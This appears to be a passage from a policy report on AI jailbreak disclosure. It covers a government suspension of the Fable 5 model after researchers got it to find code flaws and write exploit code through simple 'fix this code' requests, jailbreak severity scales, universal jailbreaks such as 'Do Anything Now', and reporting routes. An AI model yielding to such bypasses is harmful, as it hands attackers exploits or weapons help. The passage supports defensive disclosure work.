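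Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and a model can't repair a flaw it hasn't found. If Anthropic stopped Fable 5 from finding flaws, it would also make the model worse at repairing them. She concludes that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that attackers would lose nothing from a block because they could use foreign and open-weight models.

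Unlike her account, Anthropic's mentions that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The two accounts may describe the same output, since a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack and check that it fails. An attacker could try the same script on an unrepaired system.

The government has said much less about its reasons. The order contained no technical details, and on the day it was issued, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Axios's sources say Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said officials would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

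The experiment supports a better argument than these sources gave. A classifier can't tell from the words "fix this code" how hard the code's flaws are to find. If that request got Fable 5 to deal with flaws it had just refused to look for, it might also have got the model to find the very difficult ones that Anthropic wants to keep from attackers. Amazon used known and planted flaws, which make the results easy to check, but weaker models can often find such flaws too. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the bypass would work for harder flaws.

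A better test would be to ask Fable 5 to fix code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. If Fable 5 succeeded, officials would have had good grounds for alarm. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its account of its own testing.

### The comparison with 2013 and the open letter

Moussouris compares the order with a mistake from 2013. That year the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and help for organisations under attack. A researcher might have needed an export licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

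The comparison is sound in one respect, because both times regulators restricted something that attackers and defenders do in the same way. But the Wassenaar controls covered a whole category of software in many countries, while the Fable order covered two products from one company and lasted 18 days. The order may do more harm indirectly. In a later Luta Security post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris says every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single it out next.

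Other security professionals agreed with her. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reported 54 signatories, and the number later passed 100. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that the jailbreak enabled only secure code review and that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

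Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon paper, so the letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the models. The letter also contradicts Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model, which is much the same reason the official who spoke to Axios gave for leaving other companies' models alone. The safeguards had little to protect if the signatories are right, but if Anthropic's claim is accurate, any bypass deserved serious attention until someone had tested its limits.

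### Anthropic's evidence that the finding was minor

After the suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one exploit demonstration could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

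Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it had lost its newest product and needed the government to restore it. It also didn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much the testers helped, which matters because finding a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without Amazon's material.

Even so, the result is probably right for the flaws Amazon used. Many were already public, and Moussouris, who had read the paper, also thought other leading models would find them. The government lifted the controls after reviewing the evidence with Anthropic, but the company had also changed its safeguards by then, so the decision doesn't show that officials accepted the comparison. The comparison also doesn't show whether the same request would have worked on harder flaws.

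Anthropic also stresses that the jailbreak was not universal. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives "Do Anything Now" as an example of a universal jailbreak, because users of the early ChatGPT could add it to almost any forbidden request. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing before launch.

Independent testing later supported this. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an experiment in which FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. It ran them against each of four models in July, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, despite spending more than $14,200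 on the search.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the model came back with stronger safeguards, so its result doesn't show how the June version would have done. A failed search also doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. Within a week of FAR.AI's announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood every attack, to help with cyberattacks.

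Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn that narrower jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. This is true in principle, since an attacker may need only one dangerous answer. But their example, the Fable 5 suspension, shows how strongly a government reacted to a narrow jailbreak, not how much an attacker could have done with it.

### What the fix cost defenders

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops that specific technique more than 99% of the time. This appears to refute Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but Anthropic also admits that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as she had predicted.

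Anthropic chose to have Fable 5's classifiers block some harmless requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. It calls this band of probably harmless requests a safety margin. Before Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Anthropic had already made the model's margin much wider than that of any earlier model.

In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique reached only into this margin, which makes it a minor jailbreak because it unblocked something the company was blocking as a precaution. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak, Anthropic's next category up, unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour.

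Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so nobody outside the company can judge whether its benefit outweighs the disruption to legitimate work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that many security practitioners say the classifiers interfere with such work. Their complaints show that the disruption is real but not how large it is. When Fable 5 turns a programmer away, Opus 4.8 still answers, which helps with simple repairs but much less with difficult ones.

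If Anthropic's tests were right, the company made Fable 5 less useful to defenders in order to block something attackers could get from eight other models. The change may have been worth making to end the suspension, but it did little for security. Without a common way to judge severity, a company in this position has to satisfy whoever is most alarmed.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

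Anthropic proposed such a measure when the controls ended and published a fuller draft within days. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the jailbreak is helping to decide how people should rate the next one. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) applies only to cybersecurity and has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
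- **Breadth** is how many different attacks or targets the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can't then lower the level but can raise it for reasons that the axes miss, for instance if the company has no quick way to stop the jailbreak or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another known flaw.

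If the capability gain is zero, the other scores are not added and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

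Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a free logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool or model can do. The capability gain is therefore high, and the assessor goes on to the other axes. Even if the technique works only for this one flaw and scores zero for breadth, the assessor can raise the final level because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

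If someone used a jailbreak to get the same answer today, the model would be doing the same thing as before, but the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. The assessor would stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would also be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute, and the zero-gain rule leads to the same conclusion Anthropic had been giving the government, which is a reason to examine the rule closely. The rule is still sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they can already get from a free tool adds very little danger.

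The scale's weakness is that a rating depends heavily on whether a finding scores zero or one for capability gain. If a government assessor had given the Amazon finding one point, the other three axes would have counted too. "Fix this code" might then have got full marks for discoverability, since programmers could type it without knowing that it was a jailbreak. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore have moved the finding up by more than one level.

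The scale wouldn't have settled the argument between Anthropic and the government, because they disagreed about this axis. But it might have led them to the right experiment, a comparison with weaker models. Officials could have asked for one on Friday morning and seen the first results before deciding whether to act.

### The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own scale in November 2026. Kumari says in *Explained* that the scale should give developers a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

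Tom's Hardware compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum's scale has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware calls the scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

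| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | Output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Abilities close to those of the same model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | Zero if the technique works on one vulnerability | Zero if it works for one action or target, 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
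| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work | Zero if a skilled person must steer it, 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Zero if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment |
| No capability gain | Informational, and the scoring stops | Left to the company's ordinary policies and ratings |
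| Source | Anthropic | Tom's Hardware |

The Forum also judges capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. For example, attackers can already buy a service on the black market that overwhelms a website with traffic. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with this kind of attack scores zero unless it gives them a better attack than they could buy, though the Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

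That example also shows how far a severity rating can differ from the strictness of a company's own rules. Anthropic puts such attacks in its strictest category, which it wants Fable 5 to block in every case. A jailbreak could therefore get past that block and still be rated CJS-0. Anthropic would still have good reason to repair the classifier, because the same weakness might let through something worse.

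Neither scale has a component for how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older kind of score that does:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × fidelity of the output)

0DIN's example jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10. It affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak like Kuszmar's "Inception", which worked on chatbots from eight companies, would score highly on the first term even if the information it produced were already easy to find. 0DIN's score is more useful for judging how widely a defence has failed, and the two newer scales for judging what an attacker gains.

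### Objections to the scales

Both scales let companies grade themselves, although since June a company may risk losing the right to sell the model as well as its reputation. The Forum's scale would at least stop each company from choosing its own criteria, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models people jailbreak.

A researcher can use the same criteria to publish a rival score, and readers could see which component they disagree on. But the researcher would struggle to score capability gain, the most important component. To give the Forum's top score, an assessor has to know what the model can do without safeguards, and only the company and its chosen partners have a version without them. Government testers could check the company's scores if they had that version too. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas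 relevant to national security.

The moving baseline could also let companies dismiss their own jailbreaks by pointing to each other's weak safeguards. It makes sense to ignore a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, but "existing tools" may include other companies' badly protected models. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of any equally capable model scores zero. If that other model is also badly protected, xAI could dismiss jailbreaks of Grok for the same reason, even though attackers would lose access to the capability if both companies fixed their models.

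The scales could avoid this by excluding from the baseline anything another hosted model does only after a jailbreak. A fair baseline would still include what downloadable models do without their safeguards, since anyone can remove them.

Because the baseline moves, a score can also fall when nobody has fixed anything. A jailbreak rated critical in 2026 could be rated informational in 2028 because every cheap model can provide the same help by then. The lower score would correctly describe what the jailbreak adds, but the total danger from AI-assisted attacks would have grown. Anyone who used the scores to judge whether AI was becoming safer would be misled, so each score needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared.

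Both scales also leave out chemical and biological weapons, so Barton-Cooper's jailbreak of the xAI model, which produced apparent instructions for a chemical weapon, would have no score on either. Extending the scales to these weapons would be hard because nobody can safely test whether a recipe works. Anthropic's emphasis on experts would also need to change, because the main worry with these weapons is novices.

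Discoverability is the component that matters most for researchers deciding whether to publish. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, and one that is already public scores the maximum. Posting a jailbreak therefore raises its severity rating. This reflects the risk accurately, because more people can use a public jailbreak. But it creates a bad incentive, since a researcher who reports privately gets a lower score, and perhaps a slower response, than one who posts the same prompt on X.

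Giving an unpublished technique a zero also assumes that nobody else will find it. The Amazon case shows that an unpublished jailbreak can consist of words any programmer might type. The Forum's version handles this better because its zero depends on how hard the technique is to find, not on whether the finder has published it. Anthropic could fix its version by scoring each private report twice, once as it is and once as if the technique were public, and using the higher score to decide how quickly to act. Researchers would then have no reason to publish just to get a higher score.

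## Shared reporting routes outside the companies

A severity score can help one company decide how quickly to act, but someone still has to warn the other companies whose models have the same weakness. Kuszmar's "Inception" worked on chatbots from eight companies. If he had told only one of them, users of the other seven would have depended on that company to pass on the report.

In the survey behind FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Finders may not be free to warn other vendors either, because the terms of the weapons-related bounties are unclear. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks explicitly lets them do so, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

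Even a finder who is free to warn everyone has a lot of paperwork to do. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and their forms require different information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while one run by the research organisation MITRE has 53. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they often had to give largely the same information on many separate forms, and some finders presumably stop after the first.

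### CERT/CC's process

CERT/CC has handled a jailbreak that affected many vendors, and the record is public. A researcher fills in a web form, under a pseudonym if they like, and describes the product, the flaw and how an attacker would use it. Staff check the report and decide whether to help. CERT/CC warns that it may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff lack the time.

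If CERT/CC's staff accept the report, they contact the vendor and plan to publish, normally 45 days after they first try to reach it. If the vendor answers, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a fix and warns other companies that build on its product. If the vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway. The vendor and the researcher usually see a draft one or two weeks before publication.

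CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline for publication but allows a later date when a fix requires changing an industry standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help.

Reporting through CERT/CC restricts the researcher much less than an NDA does. CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own site, but the researcher owns the information and can publish it independently at any time.

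CERT/CC's staff also judge how serious a flaw is, which could be a problem for jailbreaks, since they rated even "Inception" as low severity on its own. That report probably benefited from the jailbreak affecting several services, and it might not have got as far if only one company's model had been affected.

CERT/CC may also share a report before publication with vendors whose products are unaffected, outside experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk. This makes sense for a software flaw, because a power company can take precautions before the patch arrives. But sending that company a jailbreak prompt for somebody else's chatbot would add a risk of leaks for almost no benefit, because it could do nothing with the prompt.

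The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that sponsors CERT/CC, has been setting up a separate platform for its own cases. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the platform was due to launch on 17 September 2026, and from 17 November CISA would take reports only through it. CERT/CC keeps the older portal, VINCE, so a researcher who wants both CERT/CC's help and action from CISA may have to report twice.

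### FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed a shared scheme for reporting AI flaws but did not set one up. It called for a standard report form, rules of conduct for researchers, and company programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them. It also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report on to everyone the flaw might affect.

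FLARE-AI, which Longpre and a partly different group released in July 2026, implements the form and the forwarding as free, open-source software. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the software blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

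Reporters must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The extra detail can be important to developers, who told the team that they need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used the website, another company's product or a direct connection for programmers. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name.

FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can process. The reporter can just download it, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI suggests suitable recipients. CERT/CC is one of the choices, so a researcher can start its process and notify the companies at the same time.

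Reporters using FLARE-AI estimate how severe and how common a flaw is, and each recipient makes its own judgment, because the software doesn't grade reports. The form includes a question about whether and when the reporter plans to publish, but FLARE-AI sets no embargo. Recipients said they need the answer to decide what to handle first. Among the forms in the survey, only Google's and CERT/CC's included this question.

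There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The team made changes after the researchers complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, not whether companies would fix flaws sooner, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

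Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but the paper reports no jailbreak that was submitted through the form and then fixed.

### Sharing between the companies

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement for its members to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the participants, and want the companies to use the agreement more and publish how much they use it.

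This agreement may be the quickest route between two member companies, because their engineers can exchange a prompt and a way to block it without preparing anything for the public. But an outside researcher has to persuade one member that the jailbreak matters, and then can't find out whether that member told the others. A company outside the Forum may hear nothing. Without figures on the agreement's use, outsiders can't tell whether members share many jailbreaks under it or almost none.

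### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the American government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that President Trump had ordered six weeks earlier. It uses AI to help find and sort flaws in ordinary software. News reports often call it an AI clearinghouse, which readers could mistake for one that handles flaws in AI systems.

Government agencies, software companies and operators of critical infrastructure report the vulnerabilities they find to Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, engineers from industry and government then rank the confirmed flaws and work on fixes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle coordinates this work but mostly can't order companies to fix flaws.

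It is unclear whether an independent researcher should report first to Gold Eagle or to VINCE. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes Gold Eagle as a first filter that removes duplicates and opens a VINCE case for each report that qualifies. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that anyone can report through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, and that reports then go to Gold Eagle. Both may be true for different reports. Once CISA takes a case, it tries to publish at the same time as the vendor and the researcher, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

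It is unclear whether Gold Eagle accepts jailbreaks. The White House's launch statement (2026) refers to vulnerabilities in software and networks and doesn't mention jailbreaks. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a law with a broader definition. The law counts anything in software that could help to defeat "a security control" as a vulnerability, and a safety classifier could be such a control.

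However, the same law gives CISA authority over vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure". That would include a prompt injection that lets an attacker run commands through a power company's AI agent, but it would include a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent only if the phrase were read broadly. The omission is surprising because the same administration had forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak a month before.

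### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes now and an independent organisation to take over much of the work later. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for jailbreaks on behalf of OpenAI, governments and others, and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in models from several companies. They know the problem first-hand, but the paid bounties and outside graders they recommend would also create work for people like them.

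The four changes for companies are:

- Narrower NDAs, which would still cover harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected companies.
- Published grading criteria, detailed enough for a specialist to check the result. An independent expert would ideally hear appeals, and a company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leaders and would have to count the case in its public statistics.
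- Reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of a month or two of testing on one product.
- Regular sharing of jailbreaks and defences between companies, including through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

Narrower NDAs would do more than any other change to address jailbreaks that affect several vendors, and OpenAI and Anthropic would only have to rewrite their contracts.

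The independent clearinghouse would take reports all year from users and researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade every report by one standard, with specialists examining answers that looked dangerous. It would tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help the companies share defences. Once the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish with credit. It would also pay them from a fund that the companies support and release statistics on each model.

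A researcher who used the clearinghouse could get both money and public credit, the combination that made a coordinated report attractive in the earlier comparison. The clearinghouse's statistics might be just as valuable, because they would show how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak, which nobody outside the companies can measure now.

The identity checks are the part most likely to drive researchers away. Someone who posts jailbreaks under a pseudonym may not want to show a passport, and can already report to CERT/CC under that name. The clearinghouse could require identification only from people who want to be paid or to see other researchers' material.

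No such organisation exists yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC as a first step towards one.

### One jailbreak and three vendors

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on chatbots from three companies, A, B and C. A can block it in 20 days, B can block it in 40, and C never answers the researcher's report. The table shows what would happen on each reporting route.

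| Route | Who hears first | Who grades it | When the researcher may publish | What happens about C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's bounty, with an NDA | A | A | Only with A's consent | C may never hear |
| CERT/CC, if it accepts the report | A, B and C | CERT/CC | At any time, though CERT/CC plans for day 45 | CERT/CC publishes without C's answer |
| FLARE-AI, sent only to the companies | A, B and C | Each company | Whenever the researcher decides | The researcher has to chase C |
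| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A, then other members if A shares it | Each company | Depends on A's terms | C may hear if it is a member |
| Gold Eagle, if it accepts jailbreaks | Gold Eagle's reviewers | Gold Eagle's reviewers | Together with CISA and the vendors, if possible | Nobody can order C to act |
| Proposed clearinghouse | A, B, C and government bodies | The clearinghouse | After a limited embargo | C's failure to fix it appears in the statistics |

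By day 40, A's and B's users are safe from this jailbreak. Waiting longer protects only C's users, and only if C is working on a fix without saying so. With a fixed publication date, C can't block publication indefinitely by ignoring the researcher's email, as it could if the researcher had promised to wait for all three companies.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists a vendor's failure to respond as a reason to publish early. That is reasonable with a single vendor, but here it would be a mistake, because publishing on day 25 would pressure C while B's users were still vulnerable, even though B had done nothing wrong. The researcher should keep to day 45 as long as B is making progress.

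Fixes that arrive at different times are also less dangerous here than in ordinary software, because a company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak without releasing a patch for attackers to study. A therefore has no reason to delay its fix until B is ready.

On day 45 the jailbreak still works on C, so the researcher should withhold the prompt. A general description that names C as unresponsive would let C's business customers add their own filters or switch suppliers. If even a general description would reveal the method, the researcher might say only that the jailbreak exists and that C hasn't replied.

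A researcher's best route today is probably to send the FLARE-AI report to all three companies and CERT/CC on the same day, and to stay out of A's bounty unless A agrees in writing that the others may be told. If CERT/CC declines the case, the researcher can keep to the 45-day deadline independently, but the reminders and publicity would not carry CERT/CC's name, and C might find them even easier to ignore.

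### Objections to shared reporting

CERT/CC's deadline applies whether or not a patch exists, which addresses some people's worry that an embargo on an unfixable flaw would never end. But the policy's exception for flaws that require changes to a standard or an operating system could become a loophole, because a company could argue that stopping jailbreaks requires an equally deep change to how language models work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's distinction between the prompt and a general description is more useful, because the prompt can stay secret for as long as it works while the public learns after a set period that the safeguard failed.

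Theft is a harder problem. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that attackers could steal vulnerabilities from one shared store instead of hacking a thousand organizations. She notes that CISA left the keys to some of its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities in July, while its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. Moussouris's company sells advice on handling vulnerabilities, but these are reasonable grounds for doubting Gold Eagle's security.

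FLARE-AI leaves each report with the reporter and the chosen recipients, so there is no central store to steal. But this creates more copies, and a thief needs only the worst-protected one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would be a more attractive target, because it might host collections of jailbreaks that companies use to train their classifiers. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting working prompts once every affected company had a copy, and by including only jailbreaks that no longer work in the training collections. Those old jailbreaks would still help attackers if a later model was no longer protected against them.

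Machine-written reports could also overwhelm any shared route because, as Moussouris says, people still do most of the checking and fixing. FLARE-AI might make this worse, since a program could fill in six fields and send the result to dozens of organisations. Gold Eagle removes duplicates automatically, but duplicate jailbreaks are harder to identify than duplicate reports of a software bug, because two differently worded jailbreaks may rely on the same weakness.

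Many of the reports would also be genuine, given how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found for some models. A clearinghouse would have to group them by method and have staff examine a few from each group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's identity checks would reduce the number of junk reports, and requiring a demonstration would reduce it further, though a demonstration of a weapons jailbreak is dangerous to store.

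Companies can also refuse to take part, since Gold Eagle, FLARE-AI and membership of the Frontier Model Forum are all voluntary. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the former government security chief Shane Barney says companies may hesitate to report unfixed flaws because there is little detail about how the law would protect them. He suggests protecting companies that come forward. That could persuade a hesitant company to share a jailbreak it had found, but it wouldn't make companies respond to reports from outside researchers.

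CERT/CC can publish without a company's cooperation, which is its main advantage over the voluntary schemes. But most of the vendors listed in its "Inception" note had supplied no statement, so being listed evidently didn't worry them much. A clearinghouse that published how long each company took to fix its jailbreaks would probably embarrass them more, because customers and journalists could rank the companies.

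Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that legal liability gives companies a growing reason to engage with FLARE-AI, though they think it also tempts them to ignore reports. A dated copy of the warning at CERT/CC would weaken that temptation, because a record would exist even if the company stayed silent.

A company with no reporting channel may find it easier to join a shared one than to build its own. In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and foreign partners published guidance saying that a vendor can use an outside coordinator instead of its own programme or alongside it, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). An AI company could do this by linking to CERT/CC from its website and assigning someone to answer the messages.
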